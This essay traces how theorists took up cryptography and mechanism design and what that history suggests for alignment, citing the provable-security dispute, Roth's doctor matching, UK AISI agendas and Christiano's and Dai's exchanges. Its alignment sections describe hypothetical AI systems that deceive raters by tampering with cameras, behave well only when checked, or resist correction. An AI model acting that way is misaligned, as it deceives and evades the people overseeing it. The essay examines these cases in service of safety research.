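# How theoretical computer science took up cryptography and mechanism design, and what this suggests for recruiting theorists into AI alignment

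## Theoretical computer science and the three problems

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot compute, and how much time, memory, communication or randomness they need. Its researchers, called theorists here, work mostly with proofs. Twice they have taken a practical problem from outside their field and built a lasting field on it. From the late 1970s they took up cryptography, the design of methods for communicating securely. In the late 1990s they took up mechanism design, a branch of economics about writing rules for people who act in their own interest. Governments, charities and AI companies now fund work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and want theorists to join in. Cryptography and mechanism design are the natural places to look for evidence of how that might go.

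### What theorists produce and reward

Much of the work is writing definitions, because theorists must define a word like secrecy or fairness mathematically before they can prove anything about it. A definition or model that stands in for an informal goal is called a formalization. Theorists also design algorithms, or step-by-step methods, and prove guarantees about them. When the best answer would take too long to find, the guarantee is often an approximation ratio, the worst-case factor by which a method's result can fall short of the best possible one. A route planner whose tours are never more than one and a half times as long as the shortest has a ratio of 1.5. A lower bound is a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount of some resource, such as time. Finding the best of 64 tennis players takes at least 63 matches, however the draw is arranged, because each of the other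 63 players has to lose at least once.

"Efficient" in this field usually means running in polynomial time, which means that the running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length. If a host has 100 guests, checking every pair for a quarrel takes 4,950 checks, and doubling the guest list roughly quadruples the work, so this method is polynomial. Finding the largest group with no quarrel in it by going through every possible group is not, because each extra guest doubles the number of groups. With 100 guests there are about 10^30 groups, and a computer that examined a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. The convention is crude, since a running time of n^100 counts as efficient even though it is far too slow to be practical. Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, notes the opposite problem. A function can satisfy the standard definition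 of "hard to invert" and still be easy to invert on inputs of 512 bits, because the definition covers only what happens as inputs grow.

A reduction is a proof that anyone who could solve problem A could also solve problem B, so that A is at least as hard as B. For example, someone whose calculator has a broken multiplication key but a working key for squares can still multiply two numbers by squaring their sum, subtracting the square of their difference, and dividing by four. For 7 and 5 this gives (144 − 4)/4 = 35. Squaring is therefore at least as hard as multiplying, apart from a few simple steps, and a proof that multiplying must be slow would show that squaring must be slow too.

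Theorists rely on reductions because strong lower bounds are scarce. The best-known open question in the field, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most theorists believe the answer is no. Yet Goldwasser reported in 2002 that nobody had proved even that the time needed to solve the hardest of these problems must grow faster than the length of the input. Theorists can usually offer only a conditional result, which shows that one task is hard if another is.

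A problem is worst-case hard if it is hard on at least some inputs, and average-case hard if it is hard on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Suppose someone has a shop's price list and the total from a receipt, and wants to find items that add up to that total. For arbitrary prices this is the knapsack problem, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always solves it. It is easy for an ordinary shop, because a hundred items at under $100 each can produce fewer than a million different totals in cents, and a computer can tabulate them all. It is also easy for enormous prices if each price is double the one before, starting from 1 cent, because the binary digits of the total then show which items were bought.

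Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, used the knapsack problem to make this complaint about the complexity theory of their day. They could conclude from the theory that the problem was probably hard in the worst case, but not whether it was hard for any particular list of numbers. This matters in cryptography because a code that resists attack only on rare inputs protects hardly anyone. Goldwasser gives a clearer example, in which one person multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and asks another to find a pair with the same product. This is easy if the product is even, since 2 and half the product will do, but no published method for ordinary computers does it in polynomial time when the original numbers are large primes of about the same length.

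Wigderson (2018), in *On the nature of the Theory of Computation (ToC)*, lists working principles that suggest what earns a theorist the respect of other theorists. Several go against an engineer's instincts. Theorists study problems as their size goes to infinity, even when the sizes that matter in practice are fixed, and they assume the worst about the inputs. They prove that things are impossible, because such results are useful, and they "forget reality" and play with toy models. When a report by Alfred Aho and others proposed ways to raise the field's impact and productivity, Goldreich and Wigderson (1996), in *Theory of Computation*, called its main recommendations dangerous and described their field as a fundamental science "rather than as an engineering subcontractor". They credited the field's success to the quality and independence of its researchers and to the fundamental nature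 of their questions. Both men are eminent insiders defending their own discipline, so their accounts are better evidence of what theorists value than of why theorists succeeded.

### Three practical problems

The oldest of the three problems is communicating secretly in front of an adversary. Two people want to exchange messages on a line that a third can tap. Traditionally they shared a secret key, sent in advance by courier or registered mail. Diffie and Hellman saw that this would be unworkable on computer networks, because a thousand users form 499,500 pairs and firms that have never dealt with each other will not wait for a key to arrive. A security definition has to specify the adversary's computing power and what information it can get. The adversary may have only encrypted messages, or some of the originals as well, or it may be able to have messages of its own choosing encrypted.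 The mathematician Claude Shannon had proved that perfect secrecy against unlimited computing power requires a key that holds as much information as the messages themselves, which is too much for most uses. Theorists therefore assume an adversary limited to polynomial time and aim for provable security, which means a proof by reduction that breaking a scheme in a defined sense would solve a problem believed to be hard. What the proof guarantees depends on how it defines breaking the scheme. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, required that an encrypted message give a polynomial-time adversary no useful information about the original. Cryptographers now call this requirement semantic security.

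A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments, designed for people who act in their own interest. Roughgarden (2013), in *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, shows how badly designed rules can fail such people with an example from the 2012 Olympics. Two badminton pairs had both qualified for the next round before they met, and the loser of their match would avoid a feared Chinese pair until the final, so both sides tried to lose. The organisers disqualified them, along with two other pairs who had done the same. Economists had studied mechanisms for decades, but the Internet brought the subject to computer science. Nisan and Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, observed that designers of network protocols had always assumed that each computer would follow instructions unless it was faulty or malicious, whereas computers on the Internet have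 different owners and will probably do whatever suits those owners best.

The standard example of a good mechanism is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Suppose three people submit sealed bids for a used phone. It is worth $100 to Ann, $90 to Ben and $60 to Cleo, and each bids that amount. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so Ann gets the phone for $90 and comes out $10 ahead. The table shows whether a higher or lower bid would have served her better, first against Ben's actual bid and then against a bid of $110 from Ben. Cleo bids $60 throughout.

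| Ann's bid | If Ben bids $90 | If Ben bids $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | wins, pays $90, gains $10 | wins, pays $110, loses $10 |
| $100 (her true value) | wins, pays $90, gains $10 | does not win, gains $0 |
| $80 | does not win, gains $0 | does not win, gains $0 |

Ann can't do better than bid honestly, whatever her rivals bid. Her bid decides whether she wins, but if she wins, she pays the highest rival bid, B. If B is below $100, an honest bid gains her $100 − B, the most she can gain. If B is above $100, her best option is to stay out, and an honest bid keeps her out. Overbidding can only make her buy at a loss, and underbidding can only make her miss a profitable purchase. The same holds for Ben and Cleo, so this is a truthful mechanism, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. If the winner paid her own bid instead, Ann would want to bid just over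 $90, and she would have to guess Ben's bid.

When nobody can set the rules, it is still useful to ask how much selfish behavior worsens the outcome. Roughgarden illustrates this with commuters who choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of all drivers using it. The traffic splits evenly, and everyone needs 90 minutes. Adding an instant link between the routes lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. That is never slower for the individual driver, so everyone does it, and the trip takes two hours. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium among selfish participants divided by the best achievable cost. Here the cost is travel time, so the ratio is 120 to 90, or 4/3.

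Making AI systems do what people intend is the newest of the three problems, and its definition is the least settled. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), describes alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, has used both a broader and a narrower definition. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* counts keeping AI under human oversight and control as part of alignment. The institute's call for proposals, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, limits alignment to designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and classes stopping systems that do attempt them as "AI control". Under either definition, a difficulty arises when a system's work is too long or too expert for people to check. Scalable oversight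 refers to methods by which a weaker judge can supervise systems whose work it cannot check directly. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides which was right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and analysed it using complexity theory, the field in which Christiano had trained.

### Dates, and what adoption means

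| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Diffie and Hellman propose public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without a courier |
| 1982 | Goldwasser and Micali define secure encryption in terms of what an efficient adversary can learn |
| 1999 | Nisan and Ronen present their model of algorithms for self-interested participants |
| 2010s | A few researchers with a background in theory start to work on alignment; the debate proposal follows in 2018 |
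| July 2025 | UK AISI launches the Alignment Project, an international research fund |
| February 2026 | The fund announces its first 60 grants |

A discipline adopts an outside problem, as the term is used here, when it makes the problem part of its own conferences, training and prizes. Interest from a few of its members is not enough. Diffie and Hellman published their cryptography paper in a journal of information theory, a neighbouring field, and the Information Theory Society gave them its paper award. Six years later Goldwasser and Micali presented theirs at one of the theorists' own main conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). Nisan and Ronen first presented their mechanism design paper there too. By 2013 mechanism design had also entered theorists' training, with Roughgarden teaching it at Stanford to graduate students who needed a grounding in theoretical computer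 science but none in economics. In 2012 Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Nisan and Ronen's paper shared the Gödel Prize, which goes to outstanding papers in theory. A grant programme for alignment, however generous, does not itself amount to adoption, though it may help to bring it about.

Cryptography and mechanism design are only two cases, and people study them because they succeeded. Whatever they have in common may be just as common among ventures that came to little. Theorists have made many such ventures into other fields. Wigderson surveys their models of evolution, the brain and the flocking of birds, among others, and warns against taking any of them as correct or final. Theorists have also worked on problems closer to cryptography and mechanism design, including differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect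 published statistics, and algorithmic fairness, which looks for mathematical criteria of equal treatment in automated decisions. Until someone has checked the ventures that stalled for a feature that cryptography and mechanism design share, that feature is weak evidence of why the two succeeded.

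## Whether definitions or practice should come first

Theorists who take up a practical problem have to decide how much to work out in theory before they look at how real systems behave. Goldreich, Goldwasser, Micali and Wigderson, who built much of the theory of cryptography, put definitions first. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, judge a theory by how well it works in practice, as do economists who design real markets, such as Alvin Roth.

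A story from 1976 gives some support to both camps. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (Lipton, 2010) describes a summer workshop on computer security where Gerry Popek presented a large project to prove that the core of an operating system was secure. Popek wrote a fairly simple formula from set theory on the blackboard. If a function f, defined by the system's thousands of lines of code, satisfied the formula, the system could not leak information. The team hoped to have a proof in two years. Lipton, a theorist, offered to prove it that day, and wrote a short proof on the board that every function satisfied the formula. Popek was not embarrassed, and said the team would have to find another formula.

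A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program reads a public input and a secret file, and we call it secure if running it twice on the same input and file always gives the same output. Every deterministic program meets this definition, including one that prints the file, even though the definition may sound like a guarantee that nothing unexpected gets out. A better definition requires the output to stay the same when the file changes and the input does not, which rules out a program that prints the file.

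### The case for definitions

Popek's formula was useless, but because he had written it down, Lipton, who was listening, could show this before the meeting ended. If the project had aimed only at "a secure system", he would have had nothing to refute.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) argues that cryptographers need written definitions more than other scientists do, because they face an adversary. Someone who designs for ordinary conditions can find out what is typical and plan for it, but a cryptographer's adversary acts after the design is finished and looks for whatever the designer failed to imagine. It therefore makes little sense to assume anything about the adversary's strategy, and Goldreich thinks a designer can justify assuming only a limit on its computing power. The designer also has to specify in advance everything that would count as damage, because vague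 language is good enough only for describing damage after the system has failed.

Defining security by listing every harm to prevent tends not to work. Trevisan (2007), in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, recalls a paper on electronic elections whose list of seven or more requirements was unwieldy, redundant and still incomplete. Theorists start instead from an ideal election, in which everyone votes by secret ballot and learns only the total. A voting protocol is secure if an attacker can learn or change only what it could also learn or change in the ideal election. If three people vote and the result is 3–0, everyone knows how everyone voted, but the ideal election reveals that too, so this does not make the protocol insecure. If an attacker can copy a neighbour's encrypted vote without reading it, the protocol is insecure, because nobody can do that in the ideal election. A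 list of requirements could easily have omitted copying. Goldreich (2019), in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book*, credits Goldwasser and Micali with this way of defining security.

The next step is to build a scheme and prove by reduction that it meets the definition. Without a reduction, the designer has to hope that the message format leaks nothing, that error messages are harmless, that two parts of the scheme don't interact badly, and so on. A reduction makes all of this depend on a single assumption, such as that nobody can factor large numbers quickly, which mathematicians can attack directly. Wigderson, in *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, says the "huge value" of such theorems is that they reduce a complicated scene with several hostile parties to a clean question about one function.

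Although cryptographers have to assume something, Goldreich argues against simply assuming that a scheme is secure, because some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. Goldreich's example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. When the definition first appeared, researchers wondered whether any hard problem had such proofs, and Goldreich thinks uninformed intuition still suggests not. The evidence that they exist is a theorem deriving them from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. People have plenty of experience with things that are hard to reverse but none with zero-knowledge proofs, so their intuition is more reliable about one-way functions.

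Proof also has no obvious substitute. Programmers can test a route planner on real maps, but as Trevisan points out, they can't test a cryptographic protocol against attacks nobody has thought of. Cryptographers used to treat it as a kind of validation if a scheme survived for several years. Pointcheval (2005), in *Provable Security for Public Key Schemes*, objects that some schemes survived for a long time because few people had studied them.

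Finally, a good definition can outlive the schemes that first satisfied it. Goldreich reports that Goldwasser and Micali suggested using their first encryption scheme only to agree on a key for a conventional cipher. Their definition became the basis of the field. Later researchers applied its central idea, that two things are equivalent if no efficient procedure can tell them apart, to the general study of randomness in computation.

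### The case for practice

Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, began his critique in a paper he and Menezes posted in 2004. In the published version, *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-proof method of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers.

Koblitz and Menezes's retrospective, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), gives the argument in more detail. It divides a security proof into the description of the protocol, the definition of the adversary, the assumptions, and the proof itself, and collects examples of failure in each. If the description has Bob sending Alice a certain kind of number, the proof may cover only a Bob who does so, though a real Bob can send anything. If the definition lets the adversary see only messages,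 the proof doesn't cover an adversary who also measures how long a device takes to answer. Such physical leaks have mattered since at least the 1940s, but according to Koblitz and Menezes nobody seriously tried to model them until the 2000s.

Even a correct proof in a sensible model may guarantee very little. A reduction usually shows that breaking a scheme takes at least as many steps as solving some problem, divided by a factor called the tightness gap. If the problem takes 2^80 steps and the gap is 2^40, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish in under 20 minutes. The scheme may be far stronger, but the proof gives no reason to think so. For one theorem behind lattice-based cryptography, a family of schemes intended to resist quantum computers, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2^504 at reasonable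 settings, which makes the guarantee worthless in practice.

Koblitz and Menezes also object to the word "proof". Non-specialists take it to mean something certain and too technical for them to question, so they may stop examining the protocol. Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument", because outsiders expect to be able to follow and dispute an argument. Their strongest example is a statement by the cryptographer Victor Shoup that a reduction rules out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined". This holds only for shortcuts that the model allows for, and a reader who relies on the statement when buying software may not know that there are others.

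In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) draws on economics to make the case for practice, comparing market design to building suspension bridges. The simplest model of a bridge, in which gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid, is elegant and general. But an actual bridge also has to cope with wind, water, soil and the properties of metal, which engineers often have to study with computer or physical models because they can't solve the equations. Roth argues that market designers likewise take on "a responsibility for detail" that theorists explaining markets do not have.

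Roth learned this from the market for new American doctors. In the 1940s hospitals competed so hard for students that they were hiring them two years before graduation. The profession ended this in the early 1950s with a clearinghouse, to which students and hospitals send ranked lists. In 1995, during a crisis of confidence, the clearinghouse asked Roth to direct the design of a new matching algorithm. He had a good theory to start from. A matching is stable if no student and hospital would both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists in a simple model, and gave a procedure for finding one. Each student applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices, until the applications stop. If a student prefers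 another hospital to the one she gets, that hospital has already rejected her for applicants it prefers, so it has no reason to make a private deal with her.

This argument fails when some applicants apply as couples. In the mid-1990s, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were in couples looking for two jobs together. Suppose one hospital turns Carl away to keep Beth, whose husband Alan has a provisional place at another hospital nearby. Alan's hospital then receives a better application and rejects him. The couple moves on to its next choice, a pair of jobs in another city, and Beth's hospital now regrets turning Carl away. Roth had proved in 1984 that with couples there may be no stable matching. An observer could have stopped at that result, but Roth was now a designer and needed an algorithm that would work anyway.

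The new algorithm repaired instabilities one at a time. Roth and his colleague Elliott Peranson tried it on the lists from past years, and it found a stable matching every time. In the simple theory, all applicants do at least as well when they propose to hospitals as when hospitals propose to them. On the real lists, who proposed affected only about 20 applicants a year, and in three of the five years examined, some of those applicants did better when the hospitals proposed. The theorems therefore did not hold exactly in the real market but were very nearly right, and Roth could not have learned this from the theorems themselves.

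Roth also had evidence that stability was the right goal. Both British regional clearinghouses that used stable algorithms lasted, while four of the six that used unstable ones were abandoned. The regions differed in other ways, so he and John Kagel ran a laboratory experiment with small markets of six "firms" and six "workers", who could pay to match early or wait for a clearinghouse. Early matching declined under a stable algorithm from Edinburgh but not under an unstable one from Newcastle.

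Roth's position still gives definitions a large role. Stability had been defined mathematically more than thirty years before he redesigned the match, and practice showed that it mattered and how far the theorems about it applied. But Roth could test his algorithm on past years' preference lists and expect next year's applicants to be much the same, while a cryptographer cannot test a scheme against next year's attacks in this way.

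### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

The quarrel between the cryptographers was bad-tempered. In *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, Goldreich explains that he opposed publishing the original critique as an ordinary research paper, and that the journal's editor added a preface calling it a position paper. Koblitz (2007) then took the complaint to mathematicians in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* and received a series of angry replies. Goldreich's essay likened the critics to post-modernists, and they answered with a sarcastic paragraph about the insights of post-modernism. In 2019, worried that a reader might miss the sarcasm, they stated that they "are not post-modernists" and do not oppose scientific progress. On several points, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

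Attackers have broken some schemes that their designers had proved secure. Goldreich accepts this but blames the definitions. For example, some texts required only that an attacker be unable to find the key, which is true even of a "scheme" that sends every message unencrypted. In his view, the critics confuse proofs with what is being proved. Koblitz and Menezes count the definition as part of the security guarantee, so for them the guarantee has failed. Goldreich is surely right about the logic, since a proof shows only that a scheme meets the stated definition, but the distinction doesn't help a customer whose messages have leaked.

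They also disagree about how to interpret artificial counterexamples. Many practical schemes use a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles a message of any length into a short string. Proofs about these schemes often use the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with a perfectly random function that everyone can consult. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, which Goldreich co-wrote, describes schemes that are secure in this model but insecure with every actual hash function. Damgård explains in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that such a scheme tests whether it is running in the model or in the real world, and deliberately does something insecure if it is in the real world.

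No sensible engineer would build such a scheme. Goldreich says that Koblitz and Menezes take this artificiality as a good sign, because it suggests that researchers looked for a natural counterexample and failed to find one. He replies that researchers may never have looked, and that he himself did not. He adds that what seems contrived today may not always seem so. Cryptographers once thought it far-fetched that an adversary could get any message it chose decrypted, but such attacks later harmed real systems. Goldreich would abolish the random oracle model because people mistake a sanity check for evidence of security. His co-authors on *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* did not all share his opinion of the model, and the paper acknowledges that protocols designed with it are simple and efficient and have resisted all known attacks.

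Another dispute is about steps that look unnecessary. Goldreich accuses Koblitz and Menezes of trusting a scheme after a seemingly pointless part has been removed, on the grounds that the original has a proof. But the proof is the only reason to trust the original, and it uses that part. Koblitz and Menezes give an example that points the other way, in which Hugo Krawczyk designed a variant of the MQV protocol that would come with a proof and left out a check that the proof did not seem to need. The check was there to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it. Barak (2007), in *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, reads the same episode as a success, in which careful definitions and an insistence on proofs gradually led to safer protocols. The two complaints are compatible, since both warn against deleting a step merely because one's preferred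 way of thinking gives no reason to keep it.

Some proofs are also wrong. Koblitz and Menezes think this happens often enough to undermine the claim of certainty, while Goldreich says that mistakes are far more common outside science and that the remedy is to check proofs more carefully. Lipton, who sides with the theorists but thinks the critics have a point, suggests that many proofs in cryptography don't get enough checking. He says mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others teach it, use it and find new proofs of it, and many theorems in cryptography never receive that attention. Even experts may disagree about which part of a security proof has failed. In the same article, Lipton attributed the failure of one protocol to a model that allowed for too few kinds of attack, but one of the protocol's designers replied that the model was fine and the proof had contained an error.

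By 2019 the two sides visibly agreed on a good deal. Goldreich finds the term "provable security" "quite odd and rather inappropriate", and Koblitz and Menezes call it an oxymoron. Goldreich also calls it unfortunate that theorists often disregard the overhead of a reduction, which is the critics' complaint about tightness. Both sides want simple, well-studied assumptions, and Koblitz and Menezes quote Goldwasser herself, writing with Yael Kalai, on the danger of a field in which "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure". Koblitz and Menezes also grant that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Both sides accept that definitions can be wrong, and Barak admits that cryptographers have sometimes "inadequately modeled" the situations in which attackers would find their systems.

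Researchers still disagree about how much weight a proof should carry and what to do when a definition turns out to be wrong. Barak argues that more precise definitions are the only systematic way to improve. Koblitz and Menezes think this is hopeless for physical leaks. A typical theorem about leakage assumes that no more than, say, half the bits of the key escape, and nobody can promise that about a real device. They recommend practical countermeasures chosen case by case, and warn that complicating a protocol to get such a theorem gives attackers more to exploit. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), a later attempt at a philosophy of security, combines parts of both views. It treats proofs as the only source of formal guarantees, but follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos in holding that proofs are never final, even in mathematics.

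Damgård describes a case where people have to decide whether to rely on encryption without a proof that it is secure. An adversary records all the encrypted traffic on a network where each machine has its own independent key. It then breaks into a few machines, using what it reads on one to choose the next. It can read the messages sent to those machines, and almost everyone's intuition is that it learns nothing about the other messages. But standard definitions of security cover a single key that stays secret, and at the time nobody had managed to prove the intuition from them. Theorists invented a special kind of encryption for which they could prove it, but it required extra communication and new keys for every message. Practitioners went on using ordinary encryption. Damgård sees nothing wrong with that as long as they know they are taking a risk, and he thinks theorists should keep trying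 to find out whether the risk is real.

### What evidence would favour each side

Much of this argument is empirical, but neither side has compared failure rates. Goldreich says that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but he gives no figures. Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of failures among schemes with proofs, but they don't give the total number of such schemes, which would be needed to calculate a rate. A fair comparison would measure how often schemes with and without proofs were broken, among schemes of similar age and purpose that had attracted similar attention from attackers. If the schemes with proofs did much better, Goldreich would have the stronger case. Similar rates would suggest that the proofs had added little beyond what careful engineers already supplied.

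It would also help to know what happens after a definition fails. If each repair permanently blocks a whole class of attacks, and failures become rarer, starting from definitions works even when the first ones are poor. If attackers keep finding whatever the newest model leaves out, as Koblitz and Menezes say happened repeatedly with the protocol that encrypts web traffic, practice deserves more of the credit for security. Some evidence will fit both accounts. Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest defined secure digital signatures in 1984, and Koblitz and Menezes report that this definition was still standard 35 years later. They also point out that it doesn't protect against someone claiming another person's signature as their own, which nobody had reason to worry about before people used signatures for things like online lotteries.

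How soon failures come to light may matter more than any of this. When the market for doctors went wrong, everyone could see that hospitals were hiring students two years early, and a region could drop a bad clearinghouse and try another. But someone who breaks a code has good reason to keep it secret, so its users may go on trusting it for years. The case for letting practice lead is stronger when failures are visible and easy to correct, as they were in the market for doctors. When failures stay hidden or do their damage all at once, designers can't count on practice to correct them in time, so they have more reason to define failure in advance.

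## Whether alignment can follow the path of cryptography

If an AI system behaved well only when people were checking, its failure would be hidden, like that of a code someone has secretly broken. This is a reason to define failure in advance for alignment too. Researchers disagree about whether they can do so, and about how much they can learn from the history of cryptography.

### Hopes for formalization

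UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, takes the hopeful view. It argues that high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as experiments, and it offers entropy as a precedent. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a source of messages is. A fair coin produces one bit per flip, while a coin that lands heads 99% of the time produces about 0.08. A good code can therefore record 1,000 flips of the biased coin in about 81 bits on average, and no code can do better. Without the concept of entropy, an engineer could try to shorten messages but couldn't tell when they had reached the limit. UK AISI suspects that formalizing some intuitive concepts in AI security would likewise make intractable problems approachable.

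One candidate for a formal definition is the independence of evidence. If three reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all copy the same database. An AI system defending its own work could supply dozens of reports that look independent but share a source. UK AISI wants a definition of independence strong enough to support proofs about scalable oversight, and ways to test whether the evidence on a given topic meets it.

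Another candidate is honesty, which is weaker than correctness because an honest system can be mistaken. UK AISI's first guess at a definition is that a system is honest if no small circuit of a specified kind can do much better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. The intuition is that a system is not being honest if it gives a wrong answer when it could easily have noticed the error.

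UK AISI's alignment team expects many of the gaps in current approaches to turn out to be well-defined subproblems in existing fields. The institute's *Information Theory and Cryptography* adds that impossibility proofs can steer researchers away from hopeless approaches. Some cryptographers are also optimistic. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course that covers alignment among other topics, describes cryptography as "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms".

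These are expectations, and entropy was chosen as a precedent with hindsight. Popek's formula for a secure operating system was also an attempt to formalize an intuitive concept.

### Christiano's method

In 2021 Paul Christiano described a way to work on alignment without a finished definition. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method that avoids this whatever neural networks turn out to be like, and costs little enough for developers to use. He proposes a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. He adds detail to the story, and drops it if the details contradict each other or something he knows about the world. If the story still makes sense, he repairs or abandons the method.

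His own examples begin with a system that plans actions and predicts what cameras would then record. People rate the predicted videos, and the system picks plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure case, the system has a more accurate model of the world than the raters and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so the video looks better than any real outcome could.

Christiano's first fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what the raters have missed. But the system may have learned a model of the physical world that is too complex for the assistants to reconstruct piece by piece. That model might include what code is running on a computer that no camera shows, while the assistants have no way to extract that information and warn the raters.

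The next fix is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano first imagined this failing because the system simulated everything atom by atom, but he dropped that scenario when he noticed that a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. He still found a milder failure plausible, in which the system thinks in concepts unfamiliar to people.

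Cryptographers work similarly. One person proposes a scheme, and others look for an attack that the next scheme must resist. Christiano points out that they too began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually turned these into definitions such as semantic security. This approach is appealing partly because it is fast, since thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

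Christiano concedes that the likeness is imperfect. A theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on some graph can write down the whole graph, but nobody can write down a whole story about the world. This makes it harder to agree on what counts as a failure. Someone who has broken a cipher can prove it by producing the secret message, whereas a failure story only has to seem plausible to the person judging it. Another alignment researcher objected that one can always say the system learned a rule that works in every situation the designers considered and fails in one they didn't. Christiano replied that he would start with that story and ask why the rule leads to disaster, but he agreed that deciding when to stop adding detail takes discretion. Two researchers could therefore follow the method carefully and still disagree about whether a proposal fails.

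Christiano put the chance of finding a method that holds up against his stories of how it could fail at 25–50%. He thought it about as likely that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, but no proof of safety.

### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, drew a much gloomier lesson from its history. Cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into definitions such as indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which means that an adversary who can have any other ciphertext decrypted still can't tell which of two messages a given ciphertext contains. According to Dai, the earliest deployed public-key algorithms were all broken, though later ones built on them. He expects alignment to go more slowly, because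 its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. Researchers might have roughly the right idea but be unable to identify the exact version that works.

Dai adds that ideas "in the right neighborhood" could be worse than none, because they might make people feel safe enough to build and deploy more capable systems and to neglect other precautions. Koblitz and Menezes have a similar worry about the word "proof". The harm from a half-right idea depends on whether developers would have held back without it, and on whether they can recover from a failure. Cryptographers could recover from their early broken schemes because users could replace them.

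Dai later asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography didn't make him much more pessimistic. Christiano was not sure, but he offered two reasons. The first was that, in his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and practical systems fail because nobody prioritizes dealing with those attacks. He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing a published security proof with a modern implementation. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in the proof. He said he might become more pessimistic if he saw cases where analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

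Several of the failures that Koblitz and Menezes collected fit Christiano's account, since people already knew about physical leaks and the attack on Krawczyk's protocol. But that knowledge did not prevent the failures, and cryptographers had dismissed some other attacks as far-fetched. Christiano's method requires similar judgments about which stories are plausible enough to act on.

Christiano's other reason was that alignment is mostly about not creating an adversary in the first place, and he saw no clear reason to expect that task to go the way cryptography had.

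In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano thought it obvious that recognizing a good cryptosystem is easier than inventing one. This matters for alignment because people may have AI systems propose solutions and then check them. Dai disagreed, using the example of AES, a widely used cipher. He guessed that designing it, once the background knowledge existed, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what attacks a good cipher must resist. Nobody has proved AES secure, so in his view people still don't fully know how to recognize a good cipher. Christiano was comparing the effort of checking a design with the effort of inventing it, while Dai was counting the effort of learning how to check. Much of that work has already been done in cryptography but has barely started in alignment, so Dai's comparison is more relevant for now.

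### Neural networks and the limits of theory

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022) accept that cryptography suits proofs but think theory has much less to offer for deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Their main example is computer vision. In the 1980s researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, and by the 1990s they had largely completed the geometry, but deep learning, with large amounts of data and computing power, was what finally worked. Hendrycks and Woodside say that researchers struggle to explain even in hindsight why successful techniques work, and that doctoral students in the theory of machine learning readily admit it has not yet guided practice. They also point out that encryption is only part of protecting information, since proofs about an algorithm don't prevent private keys from being exposed.

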